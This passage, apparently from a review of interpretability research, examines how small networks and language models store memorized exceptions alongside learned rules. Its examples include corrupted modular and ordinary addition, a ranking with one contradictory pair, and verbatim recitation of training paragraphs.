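Filtering also requires knowing what the rule looks like in the weights, which seriously limits its use even on closely related tasks. In modular multiplication, the weights show no useful waves when the numbers are in their usual order. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* shows that waves appear when the numbers are reordered as successive powers of a suitable base, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Someone who didn't know to reorder the numbers could filter a network that multiplies perfectly and find nothing. No one knows what rearrangement to try for a network that recognizes frogs.

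### Separate neurons or mixed signals

Liu and Lu therefore also tried to separate rule and memory by choosing whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had done. They ranked neurons either by IPR or by a measure they call strength,

Str = max|w| · φ(max|u| + max|v|),

which is the most a neuron could contribute to any score and assumes nothing about waves. They kept the top-ranked neurons, choosing the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of clean sums. From the bottom of the ranking, they took the smallest group that could still reproduce the corrupted answers to a chosen standard. In wide enough networks, the two groups had no neurons in common.

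The neurons outside the top group must have contained part of the rule, even though this result seems to support separate groups of neurons. Keeping only the top group improved accuracy on new sums much less than filtering the whole network did. Filtering the top group as well raised accuracy further, but it remained well below the accuracy from filtering all the neurons.

The IPR can easily miss such a contribution. Suppose a neuron has 10% of its squared strength in one frequency and the other 90% spread evenly over the remaining 48. Its IPR is 0.1² + 48 × (0.9/48)² = 0.027, barely above the 0.02 of a completely flat spectrum, so Doshi and colleagues' ranking would place it among the memorizing neurons. But the filter would keep its 10%, and if the phases fit, hundreds of such neurons together could add substantially to the rule's score.

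The pruning results are compatible with this. Doshi and colleagues' network already got nearly all new sums right before pruning, so the faint contributions of low-IPR neurons could not have raised its accuracy much, and the effect of removing them was easy to miss. With 80% of the answers corrupted, even faint contributions matter to how well the network applies the rule. The studies also differ in activation, loss and training time, so corruption alone may not account for the difference.

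Most likely, some neurons serve mostly the rule and others mostly the exceptions, with a sharper division at moderate corruption, but many contain both signals. If so, removing neurons can suppress the exceptions without recovering the whole rule. The evidence that the exceptions override the rule is stronger, since it comes from the paired scores, pruning and filtering.

These networks almost have to override the rule rather than suppress it, though, because they have only one hidden layer. Each neuron adds directly to the scores, and none can switch another off. Deeper networks, including transformers that learn ordinary addition, could in principle detect an exception in one layer and suppress the rule in the next.

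Liu and Lu took a transformer trained on modular addition with corrupted answers and kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of corrupted answers it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. This separated the rule from the memorized answers much less completely than in the two-layer networks. Some memorized answers remained, either because they use the same frequencies as the rule or because the transformer forms them before the filtered layer.

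## Wrong sums and wrong two-step answers in small transformers

A later layer of a transformer can use what an earlier layer computed, so the network could use part of the rule to recall an exception. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for this by training small transformers on two tasks with a few wrong answers in the data. They concluded that recalling a wrong answer relies on the steps that compute the rule.

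### The two tasks

The first task is ordinary addition of two numbers between 1000 and 4999, which the network reads and writes digit by digit. The network has four layers and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. The training set has 40,000 sums, about 0.25% of the 16 million possible, and the test set has another 10,000. In the main experiments, 5% of the training sums, or 2,000, have a wrong answer. Each wrong answer is a random number that differs from the true sum in every digit, so partly correct addition doesn't help the network produce it. For example, the network might train on 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the true sum is 5485.

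The second task consists of questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the training data, Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen, and the network has to combine the two facts. Du and colleagues invented three groups of 20 people and 20 relations, which gives 400 facts for each step and 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 questions. The network trains on all the facts, each in five wordings, and on 6,400 of the questions, 320 of which have a wrong answer. This task needed eight layers because networks with four were too weak.

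In both tasks the researchers looked only at the first part of the answer, the thousands digit of the sum or the person's name. For addition, they did this because the first digit largely determines whether the network follows the rule or the exception. When they gave a network a problem whose wrong sum it had memorized, followed by the correct first digit, it completed the true sum almost perfectly. After "3012 + 2473 = 5", for instance, it would write 485.

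### First the true answer, then the trained one

By training step 4,000 of 12,000, the network gave the true first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen those answers. Each step used 2,048 sums, so by then it had trained on every wrong answer about 200 times. It began switching to the wrong answers only after step 5,000. At the end of training, it gave the wrong answers to nearly all the mislabeled sums and still got nearly all new sums right. On the two-step questions, the network also gave true answers before switching to the wrong ones, but it never reached 100% on the true answers to the mislabeled questions.

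Before the switch, the network's accuracy on mislabeled sums, measured against the true answers, closely matched its accuracy on new sums, so it was processing mislabeled sums much like sums it had never seen. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) reports a related pattern in language models. Across several models and tasks, their accuracy on training problems before they memorize them is close to their accuracy on test problems.

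### The true digit in the middle of the network

Du and colleagues then checked whether the trained network still computes the true answer to a sum it has memorized wrongly. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer to show what the network would answer if it stopped there. The layers are numbered 0 to 3. After layer 2, the logit lens gave the true first digit for about 50% of the memorized sums and the trained wrong digit for about 10%. After layer 3, it gave the true digit for about 0% and the wrong digit for about 100%.

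The 10% is close to chance. The first digit ranges from 2 to 9, so a reading that misses the true digit will match a randomly chosen wrong one about one time in seven. Half the readings miss the true digit, so chance alone gives about 7%. The wrong answer therefore becomes readable almost entirely in the last layer.

The 50% is harder to interpret. The first digit of a sum is the total of the two thousands digits, plus 1 if the remaining digits carry over, which they do about half the time. A layer that had added the thousands digits but not yet computed the carry would therefore show the true first digit for about half of all sums. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which requires no training, because a probe could learn which pairs of thousands digits go with which answer and score 50% by itself. But the network could also have computed only this partial result. Separate figures for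 sums with and without a carry would settle whether it had.

Either way, the network does at least part of the addition even for sums it has memorized. Du and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much larger language model, which they reset to random weights and trained only on addition. Again, the true digit was readable in earlier layers and the wrong one replaced it in later layers.

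On the two-step questions, a probe applied after layer 5 found the right person for more than 30% of the memorized wrong answers, compared with 5% for guessing. Each probe was trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest, which included only about 64 mislabeled questions. Even with so few questions, 30% is far above chance, but the exact figure is unreliable.

### Overlapping circuits

If the network computes both kinds of answer in much the same way, it should use many of the same connections for both. To find the circuit for each, Du and colleagues estimated the importance of every connection between attention heads and MLP blocks. They multiplied how much the connection's signal changes when activity from another input is swapped in by how strongly the output depends on that signal. They then looked for the set of connections that could recover a given share, from 90% to 99%,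 of the network's normal preference for its answer.

The table gives the size of each circuit as a share of all connections. The last column shows how much of the rule's circuit is also in the exceptions' circuit.

| Task | Share recovered | Rule's circuit | Exceptions' circuit | Part of the rule's circuit in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 90% | 7% | 6% | 63% |
| Two-step questions | 99% | 19% | 37% | 95% |
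| Addition | 90% | 24% | 64% | 97% |
| Addition | 99% | 59% | 75% | 99% |

Du and colleagues infer that memorization builds on the rule's mechanism, because the rule's circuit lies almost entirely inside the larger circuit for the exceptions. The addition results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the exceptions' circuit includes 64% to 75% of all connections and so would contain most of any randomly chosen circuit. The two-step questions are more convincing at 99%, where the exceptions' circuit contains 95% of the rule's circuit but would contain only 37% of a random one. At 90%, however, more than a third of the rule's circuit lies outside the exceptions' circuit, and the rule's circuit is slightly larger.

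Some overlap is also unavoidable, because the network has to read "Adam", "mentor" and "crush" and bring them to the position where it writes the answer, whether it answers by rule or from memory. Two mechanisms could share the connections that do this and still be separate otherwise.

### Erasing Drew

The two-step task allows a more direct test, because the rule has a known intermediate result. To answer "Helen" by rule, the network must first work out that Adam's mentor is Drew. If the training data wrongly give the answer as "Paul", a network that had memorized that answer could produce it without identifying Drew.

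Du and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the intermediate person from the residual stream at one layer, then removed the directions the probe had used. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until the probe's accuracy fell below 10%, usually within three rounds, then ran the rest of the network on the altered stream. The probability of the right answer to new questions fell most, but the probability of memorized wrong answers also fell substantially, especially when they made the change at layer 2.

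So the network seems to use Drew to recall "Paul", but it can't use Drew alone. Each combination of intermediate person and second relation occurs in 20 of the 8,000 questions on average, and nearly all the training questions with this combination have the answer "Helen". To give "Paul" for only one of them, the network also needs some information from "Adam" or "mentor".

Two things weaken the result. Adam and "mentor" together determine Drew, so the directions that identify Drew may also help identify the question, and erasing them could damage a memorized answer that doesn't use Drew. The controls are also mild. Du and colleagues removed only one direction, either that of a random vector or that of the average signal for the intermediate people. A probe that tells 20 people apart can use up to 20 directions, so three rounds could remove as many as 60 of the stream's 256. Removing as many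 random directions would be a fairer control, since losing that many might hurt memorized answers whatever the directions contain.

### Heads that fetch the digits

The researchers also ablated attention heads by making each position attend only to itself, which stopped the head from bringing in information from other positions. In the two-step task, one important head fetches the first person, two fetch the first relation, and one fetches the second relation. Either of the two first-relation heads can fetch the relation alone, so the researchers ablated them together. Each of these ablations greatly weakened the answers to new questions and weakened memorized answers less.

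Ablating the heads that fetch the thousands digits also harmed new sums more than memorized ones. Ablating the heads that fetch the hundreds digits harmed memorized sums about as much as ablating the thousands-digit heads did, but hardly affected new sums. This makes sense because the hundreds digits affect the first digit of a true sum only through the carry, but are as useful as any other digits for recognizing a particular sum.

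If a network stored an exception in a look-up mechanism, it would need the whole key to retrieve it, so losing any part of the key should destroy the memory. A distributed encoding would draw on many signals at once and survive the loss of some. Du and colleagues found milder damage, which they take as evidence for a distributed encoding.

However, a look-up table that tolerates an incomplete key would also pass this test. The thousands, hundreds and tens digits of both numbers allow 160,000 combinations, four times the number of training sums, so they usually identify one training sum without the units digits. The same is true of any three of the four digit places, so a network could lose one pair of digits and still find the right entry. The result is evidence against a table that requires an exact match.

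### Outlier heuristics

For addition, Du and colleagues traced the change to single neurons. They started from a finding they credit to Nikankin and colleagues, that language models do arithmetic with many rough heuristics, each carried out by a few MLP neurons. One neuron might respond whenever a sum falls in a certain range. Together, such neurons narrow down the answer, though none gives it alone.

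The researchers compared the finished network with a copy saved at step 1,000, which already gave the true first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums. The finished network had memorized, for example, 3536 + 4028 = 6108, though the true sum is 7564. To find which neurons produced the incorrect 6, the researchers replaced each neuron's activity in the finished network with its activity in the earlier copy and measured how much this weakened the wrong answer.

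The most influential neuron responded strongly to sums between 2000 and 4000 and between 7000 and 9000. In the earlier copy, its activity for 3536 + 4028 was 2.07. After memorization, it still responded to the same ranges in a noisier pattern, but its activity for this one sum had dropped to 0.18. It therefore gave much less support to an answer in the 7000s. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, meaning a heuristic that still works in general but not for a memorized input. They found the same pattern for other wrong sums.

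Such changes could produce the wrong answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose addition puts the digit 7 ahead of 6 by 5 points, and each unit of this neuron's activity favors 7 over 6 by 1 point. The drop from 2.07 to 0.18 then reduces the lead by 1.89. Three neurons with similar drops would reduce it by 5.67, enough to make the network answer 6 without any neuron that stores 6108.

To test whether such changes account for memorization in general, they replaced the activity of a whole MLP layer with that of the earlier copy and left the weights alone. They measured the effect as

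faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt),

where ℓ is the average score of the answer the network normally gives. ℓ_clean comes from an ordinary run, ℓ_corrupt from a run in which all the MLP activity comes from a different sum, and ℓ_patched from the run with the replacement. If the three scores were 10, 2 and 4, the faithfulness would be (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25.

The replacement sharply reduced faithfulness for the memorized answers but only slightly affected it for new sums, where accuracy rose to 100%. The lower layers mattered less, since even substituting activity from an unrelated sum there did only mild damage. So the exceptions depend on MLP activity in the higher layers, which agrees with the logit lens results.

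The experiment provides less evidence about how the network stores the wrong answers. The earlier copy had not memorized any, so activity copied from it would erase a memory that runs through the MLP blocks, whether that memory consisted of small shifts in existing neurons or of new neurons used only for the wrong answers. The copied activity would also tend to preserve the rule, which the earlier copy applied correctly. Stronger evidence comes from the fact that the copied activity still worked after 11,000 further steps of training. The neurons must have largely kept their old roles, which favors small adjustments over a separate store.

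### Whether the memory switches off, overrides or uses the rule

A complete switch is the least likely of the three arrangements. The true digit is readable at layer 2, and erasing Drew weakens the memory of "Paul". Neither should happen if the network recognized a mislabeled example at the start and sent it to a separate look-up.

Du and colleagues say in one place that the network overrides the rule's output, and in another that it builds on the rule instead of overriding it. Both descriptions can be right, because they apply to different steps. The network replaces the rule's final answer in the last layers, but apparently relies on the rule's intermediate results to do so. In 3536 + 4028, the neuron that helped produce the 7 also helps produce the 6 by becoming inactive.

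This differs from modular addition, where removing a network's most periodic neurons could make it give more of the corrupted answers. Those networks have a single hidden layer, so they have no intermediate result that a memorized answer could depend on. Erasing the network's representation of Helen instead of Drew would be a closer comparison. If the true answer merely competes with the trained one at the end, erasing Helen should make "Paul" more likely.

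The networks are tiny, and their size may have influenced the result. Du and colleagues used the smallest models that could both memorize and generalize well. An eight-layer network half as wide as their addition model could not memorize all the wrong sums. A network with little spare capacity may be more likely to adapt existing neurons, while a larger one could use separate neurons. The test on Qwen2.5-0.5B covers only the order in which the two answers become readable, not the circuits or the role of intermediate results.

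They also kept the share of wrong answers between 2% and 10%, well below the 35% and 80% in the studies of modular addition. All the networks started from random weights, so none had learned addition or language beforehand, and all answered without writing out intermediate steps. The addition results cover only the first digit of each answer. The network could produce the other three digits of 6108 based on the 6 it had just written, which would be a different kind of recall.

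### Which comes first, the rule or the exceptions

Earlier work had already suggested that networks learn patterns before noise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels random. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise. This result shows the order only for the data as a whole, whereas Du and colleagues tracked the mislabeled examples themselves. Arpit and colleagues also trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data. With true labels, nearly all the networks got certain images right and certain others wrong, which suggests that some images fit simple patterns that every network finds early. With random labels, the images differed much less in how many networks got them right.

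A network can learn the true classes even when 80% of the labels are random, because the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits. Among pictures of a 3, about 28% are labeled 3, and only about 8% are labeled with each of the other digits.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, gave every training image in MNIST a wrong label. Accuracy on new images dropped to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the true class. So a network first learns whatever the labels have in common, which may not be the rule the researchers have in mind.

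A similar order appears when a language model learns from rewards for correct answers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, half of them with a wrong answer key. At first, the model's most frequent answer became correct more often on both kinds of problem, but later its accuracy on the problems with a wrong key fell behind.

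Part of the reason is the training method. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the average. If none of them reaches the wrong answer in the key, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it can't learn a wrong answer until it has produced it. Earlier training had also taught this model a good deal of mathematics, which explains part of its head start on the rule.

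Whether a network learns the rule before it memorizes can depend on the amount of data. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained small transformers to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores for aligning two short strings of DNA letters. After each table, the network also had to write four random bits, which it could only memorize. With few training examples, it learned the tables and the random bits at about the same pace and did poorly on new tables. With more examples, it learned the tables first, and the random bits took longer. Unlike a wrong sum, the random bits don't contradict the rule, so they show how fast a network memorizes without that conflict.

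More varied data can have a similar effect. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a transformer predicts sequences that come from a fixed set of random processes. It can memorize the processes or estimate the pattern from each sequence as it reads. When the set was large enough, the network learned the general method without memorizing the processes first.

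In modular addition, networks often memorize before they learn the rule, the reverse of the order in ordinary addition. This happens in grokking, and Liu and Lu's networks also fitted corrupted answers slightly faster at the start. The order differs because in ordinary addition larger numbers have larger sums, so a network that uses only the leading digit of the first number, such as a 4, can already rule out several answers. In modular addition, one of the two numbers alone gives no information about the result.

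Experiments by So and colleagues support this explanation. The researchers trained transformers on simple rules that update a row of zeros and ones, where each new cell depends on the old cell and its two neighbors. Under one such rule, Rule 90, knowing a single old cell doesn't help predict the new one, just as knowing one addend doesn't help predict the sum in modular addition. When the researchers chose training examples in which single cells did help, the network learned the rule faster, even though the test examples had no such bias.

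The order of learning may also affect where a network stores the exceptions. Du and colleagues' networks could already add and combine facts when they began to memorize, so small changes to existing neurons were enough. A network that memorizes first has no working rule to adapt. This might help explain why Doshi and colleagues found neurons that mostly served the exceptions in modular addition, although their networks also had fewer layers and were trained on far more wrong answers. One could test this by training two copies of the same transformer, one on the correct sums first and the other on the wrong sums first, and comparing their circuits.

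## An ordering with one exception

Learning an exception can also change a network's answers to other inputs, as when Plaut and colleagues' reading network rhymed "grook" with "book". Cheng and Lippl (2026) worked out exactly how this happens in a simple network that learns a ranking and one pair that contradicts it (*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*).

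The rule is that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Psychologists call applying this rule transitive inference. They look for it in people and animals by training them only on neighboring pairs and then testing them on pairs further apart.

Neural networks can usually do it too. Geerts, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on neighboring pairs from a ranking of seven images (*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, 2025). The transformers did better than chance on unseen pairs, however far apart the images were in the ranking. Singh found that similar transformers arranged the items along a line in almost perfect rank order (*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, 2026). A network can compare any two items by their positions on such a line, but no positions on a line can represent a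 loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Nine items and one loop

The items are numbered 1 to 9, with 1 at the top. The network trains on the eight neighboring pairs, from "1 above 2" to "8 above 9", and on one exception, "6 above 4". Because the neighboring pairs include "4 above 5" and "5 above 6", items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

This leaves 27 of the 36 possible pairs unseen. Cheng and Lippl count 11 of them as tests of the rule. Item 1 should rank above 3, item 7 should rank above 9, and items 1, 2 and 3 should each rank above items 7, 8 and 9. The other 16 unseen pairs all include an item from the loop, and Cheng and Lippl set no correct answer for them.

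Applying the rule around the loop also implies that 4 ranks above itself, so logic alone does not justify these answers. Cheng and Lippl assume that an exception is usually local and leaves the wider order intact. They checked this with poker, where the odds of one starting hand beating another also form loops. They drew sets of nine hands with the same structure as the training pairs, and in most cases the expected hand was more likely to win.

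### Ranks plus a stored response

The network in the theory has one very wide hidden layer with random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the output weights and penalizes large ones, a method called kernel ridge regression. For a pair (j, k), the network should output 1 if j ranks above k and −1 if it ranks below. Cheng and Lippl proved that its output after training is

- r(j) − r(k) for an unseen pair,
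- m·y + (1 − m)(r(j) − r(k)) for a trained pair.

Here r(j) is the rank the network has learned for item j, y is the trained answer, and

m = α / (α + 1/c),

where α depends on the hidden layer and a larger c means weaker regularization.

The formula for trained pairs can also be written as r(j) − r(k) + m[y − (r(j) − r(k))]. The network's output is the difference in ranks plus a stored response that closes a fraction m of the gap between that difference and the trained answer. The stored response for "6 above 4" has no effect on any other pair. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) had proved more generally that, in a broad class of such models, a response tied to one combination of inputs affects only combinations that were in the training data.

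The number α measures how far the hidden layer represents the two items jointly instead of separately. It depends on how similar the layer's activity is for different pairs:

α = 1 − 2(o − d) / (s − d),

where s is the similarity of a pair to itself, o its similarity to a pair with one of the same items in the same position, and d its similarity to a pair with neither. Set s to 1 and d to 0. If o is 0.5, each item accounts for half of the similarity on its own, and α is 0. If o is 0, sharing one item makes no difference, and α is 1. A network with ReLU neurons has an α of about 0.15, which corresponds to an o of 0.425, and typical values for networks with one hidden layer lie between 0 and 0.3.

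With α = 0.15 and weak regularization (c = 100), m = 0.15/0.16 ≈ 0.94, so the network reproduces its trained answers almost exactly. With stronger regularization (c = 1), m = 0.15/1.15 ≈ 0.13, and the ranks largely determine the output even for trained pairs.

### How the exception changes the ranks

If α is 0, m is also 0 and the network can use only its ranks. No ranks can satisfy all three pairs in the loop, so the network gives items 4, 5 and 6 the same rank, which spreads the error evenly. It gets all 11 test pairs right but cannot store the exception. If α is 1, every rank is 0 and the network is a lookup table. It can store any trained pair but outputs 0 for every unseen one.

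Between these extremes, the exception changes the ranks. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) had already solved the case without an exception, where the ranks always fall from the first item to the last. The table shows the ranks the formulas give for α = 0.15.

| Item | No exception, very weak regularization | Exception, very weak regularization | Exception, c = 1 |
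|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 7 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| 9 | −1.24 | −1.15 | −0.29 |

Learning "6 above 4" moves item 6 up and item 4 down until they swap places. It also pulls items 3 and 7 toward each other. Under very weak regularization, item 3's lead over item 7 shrinks from 0.70 to 0.30. At c = 1, item 7 is ahead by 0.04, so the network gets this unseen pair wrong, though it gets the other ten test pairs right. No chain of trained pairs leads from 7 up to 3. An earlier version of the work, *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025), describes the effect as a second ranking that opposes the first.

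Sports ratings would shift in a similar way. Item 6 wins two of its three trained comparisons and item 4 wins only one of three, so item 3's only win is over a weak opponent and item 7's only loss is to a strong one.

Cheng and Lippl explain the shift by the cost of the weights. Up to a constant factor, the penalty on the weights is

2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared ranks) + 1/α × (sum of squared stored responses).

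Suppose the ranks fall by 1 at each step from item 1 to item 4, and again from item 6 to item 9. If items 4, 5 and 6 all have rank 0, the stored responses can stay small, but the outer ranks are large, from 3 for item 1 to −3 for item 9. The ranks are smaller if each run of four is centered on zero (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), but this puts item 7 (0.5) above item 3 (−0.5), and the stored responses then have to correct larger errors inside the loop.

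Training settles on a compromise between the two options. At α = 0.15, the penalty multiplies squared stored responses by 6.7 and squared ranks by 2.4, so the network stays closer to the first option. At α = 0.5, the factors are 2 and 4, which favors the second. A network that represents pairs more jointly can therefore store the exception with a smaller penalty, but it distorts the ranking more.

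Regularization affects the order of the ranks in the same way. In the formulas, the ranks depend on α and c only through the ratio (1 + 1/c)/(1 − α). With these nine items, item 7 overtakes item 3 when the ratio exceeds 1.5. Under very weak regularization, this happens when α is above 1/3, which is outside the typical range. At α = 0.15, it happens when c falls below about 3.6. Adding items outside the loop makes such errors much more likely, while lengthening the loop has a weaker effect.

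In modular addition, weight decay could remove the wrong answers and leave the rule intact. Here, stronger regularization makes the network wrong on "4 above 5" and "5 above 6" while it keeps the exception. At c = 1, its outputs for those two pairs have fallen to about zero, but it still outputs 0.40 for "6 above 4". This is probably because the exception is one of only nine training pairs and shares an item with four of the others. The corrupted sums had random answers, so their effects on the rule could largely cancel.

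The ranks also make it harder to locate the exception by ablation. With all its stored responses removed, the very weakly regularized network in the table still puts item 6 above item 4, by 0.39, because its ranks favor the exception. But it gets "4 above 5" and "5 above 6" wrong, so the ablation seems to show that the stored responses hold these two ordinary pairs and not the exception.

Memorization can distort a rule even without an exception. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a similar model that adds two numbers between −4 and 4 after training only on pairs that include a 0. The model learns part of each training answer as a response to that specific pair, so that part is missing for new pairs. In one example, all its answers to unseen sums are a third too small, so it gives 4 for 2 + 4. Image networks trained to add pictured digits also gave answers that were too small by a constant factor.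 Shrinking every answer by the same factor keeps the answers in the same order, but an exception moves some ranks up and others down, which can reverse their order.

### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four pretrained language models (Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B) on rankings with and without an exception. In most tests, each training example was a yes-or-no question about whether one sports team would beat another. The researchers used 100 random orderings of real baseball teams and 100 of fictional teams such as the Biloxi Shrimp. They also used 50 orderings of poker hands by their odds of winning and 50 with those odds reversed.

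They trained all the weights (in the two smaller models only), a small set of added weights (LoRA), or only the output layer. They treated accuracy below 50% on a pair as corresponding to an output with the wrong sign in the theory.

When the ordering had no exception, the models generally did better than chance on unseen pairs, though LoRA worked less well than the other methods. With the exception, they still did better than chance on pairs within the top three and within the bottom three. Results varied much more for the trained pairs in the loop and for unseen pairs that compare the top three with the bottom three. Some models did well on these, while others scored below 50%, which means their errors were systematic.

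The predicted errors also appeared when Cheng and Lippl trained only the output layer and strengthened the regularization. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on "4 above 5" and "5 above 6" fell much faster than accuracy on "6 above 4". Accuracy eventually dropped below chance for the unseen pair 3 and 7, and it also declined for 1 and 3, but not below chance. In models with all their weights trained, adding one item to each end of the ranking hurt performance more than making the loop two items longer, as the theory predicts.

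The regularization results support the theory less than they may seem to. Training only the output layer leaves the rest of the language model fixed, which is almost the situation the theory describes, and Cheng and Lippl say that the close match is not too surprising. Training all the weights is a harder test. The systematic errors appeared there too, but Cheng and Lippl did not vary the regularization. With LoRA, they varied the number of added weights, which many researchers regard as another way to limit how much a model changes. Accuracy often improved with fewer added weights, an effect the theory does not capture.

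The models' prior knowledge also affected their performance in ways the theory leaves out. When the ordering had no exception, they usually did better on the true poker order than on the reversed one, but there was no consistent difference once an exception was included.

All these tests compare answers, so they do not show whether a language model contains both ranks and separately stored responses. Singh found sizes and digits represented in rank order inside a pretrained language model, but neither ordering included an exception. One could look for the distortion directly by training two copies of a model, one with the exception and one without, and comparing their ranks with a probe. If the theory applies, items 3 and 7 should be closer together in the copy that learned the exception.

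The theory also covers only rankings that a network stores in its weights during training. When Geerts and colleagues trained transformers on rankings that changed with every prompt, again asking only about neighboring pairs, the transformers learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. They showed no general ability to infer unseen pairs.

Large language models can often make such inferences from a prompt, but they apparently use a different method. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested 18 of them on familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and on new orderings given in the prompt. In 15 of the models, accuracy on familiar orderings rose with the distance between two items, as expected if the model compares ranks. In new orderings, accuracy fell with distance, as expected if the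 model works through the pairs one step at a time. A model that reasons step by step has no learned ranks that an exception in the prompt could distort, but the exception could still mislead it when it uses that pair.

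## Passages that language models recite word for word

Language models can memorize whole paragraphs as well as single answers. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 125 million weights. It was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text and code. When given a magazine's newsletter sign-up notice up to the words "offers via email from", the model continued "TIME. You can unsubscribe at any time" and went on reciting the notice.

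The rule here is general prediction, meaning what a model has learned about language as a whole and can apply to text it has never seen. After "offers via email from", general prediction allows many company names, and the next sentence could take many forms. A recited passage is an exception in the sense that training on it singles out one of many equally good continuations. Unlike 3 + 4 = 9, it doesn't contradict a rule. When Stoehr and colleagues changed one word of the prompt, the model wrote a fluent description of the newsletter instead of reciting the passage.

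### Measuring recitation

The usual test splits a training passage into a prefix and a continuation. The model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). If the output matches the true continuation exactly, the passage counts as memorized. Stoehr and colleagues used 50 tokens for each half. Studies of Pythia, a family of open models also trained on the Pile, often use 32.

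This all-or-nothing test makes recitation look fragile. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, completes 32 in a row only 52% of the time. At 0.90, it does so 3% of the time. Slight damage almost anywhere in a network can therefore seem to wipe out a memory. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not get Pythia to recite 10% to 20% of the sequences they drew from an existing list of passages it recites. They suspect that small numerical differences in their hardware and software were the cause.

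Counting the matching tokens up to the first mistake has a similar weakness. In one of Stoehr and colleagues' examples, a changed prompt made the model write "03 in your inbox every week" instead of "three actions in your inbox every week". The match length dropped to zero, even though the model went on to recite nearly all of the memorized text.

Other studies count the share of positions that match. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) did this for 20 models from six families. Most sequences scored low, with a sharp spike at a full match, so the exact cutoff for counting a sequence as memorized matters little for an undamaged model. Greedy decoding can miss passages that a model recites only some of the time, so *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses ten continuations per prompt.

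### Text that a model can guess

Some matches are not exceptions, because the prefix largely determines the rest of the passage. Any competent model can continue the sequence 41, 42, 43, even if it has never seen it.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examined sequences that Pythia-6.9B recites even though they seem very rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, 17% continued a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common patterns. The other 21% had near-copies in the training data, which a count of exact copies had missed because their spacing, punctuation or wording differed.

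Much of what models recite may be text that is easy to predict. Chen and colleagues classed 74% of Pythia-12B's recited sequences as strictly structured text, such as code or mathematics, and only 9% as free prose. In all five model families they compared, free prose made up a larger share of the recited sequences in the biggest model than in the smallest. Results about recitation in a small Pythia model may therefore apply mostly to code.

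By Feldman's measure of memorization, a guessable passage scores near zero, like an ordinary sum.

### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr and colleagues compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M recites in full with 12,422 on which it makes a mistake within the first eleven tokens. For a sample of each, they computed gradients, which measure how strongly the error on the continuation depends on each weight. The gradients were smaller overall for memorized paragraphs, which the model already predicts well. They were also concentrated in the lower layers, while gradients for the other paragraphs were more in the higher layers.

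The researchers also looked for weights that would weaken a memory without disturbing other text. They used the gradient of

−L(memorized paragraph) + D(other paragraphs),

where L is the error on the memorized continuation and D measures how far the predictions for other paragraphs have moved from the original ones. Training to reduce this sum raises L and keeps D small. By both measures, one attention head stood out, head 2 in layer 1. The numbering starts at 0, so this is the second of twelve layers. The agreement adds little, however, because D is at its minimum before any weight has changed and contributes nothing to the gradient there.

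To see what this head does, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prefix by how common they are in the whole collection and added up the attention each head gives to each rank. Head 2 tended to give less attention to more common tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and frequency. In the newsletter notice, it attends mainly to distinctive tokens such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email".

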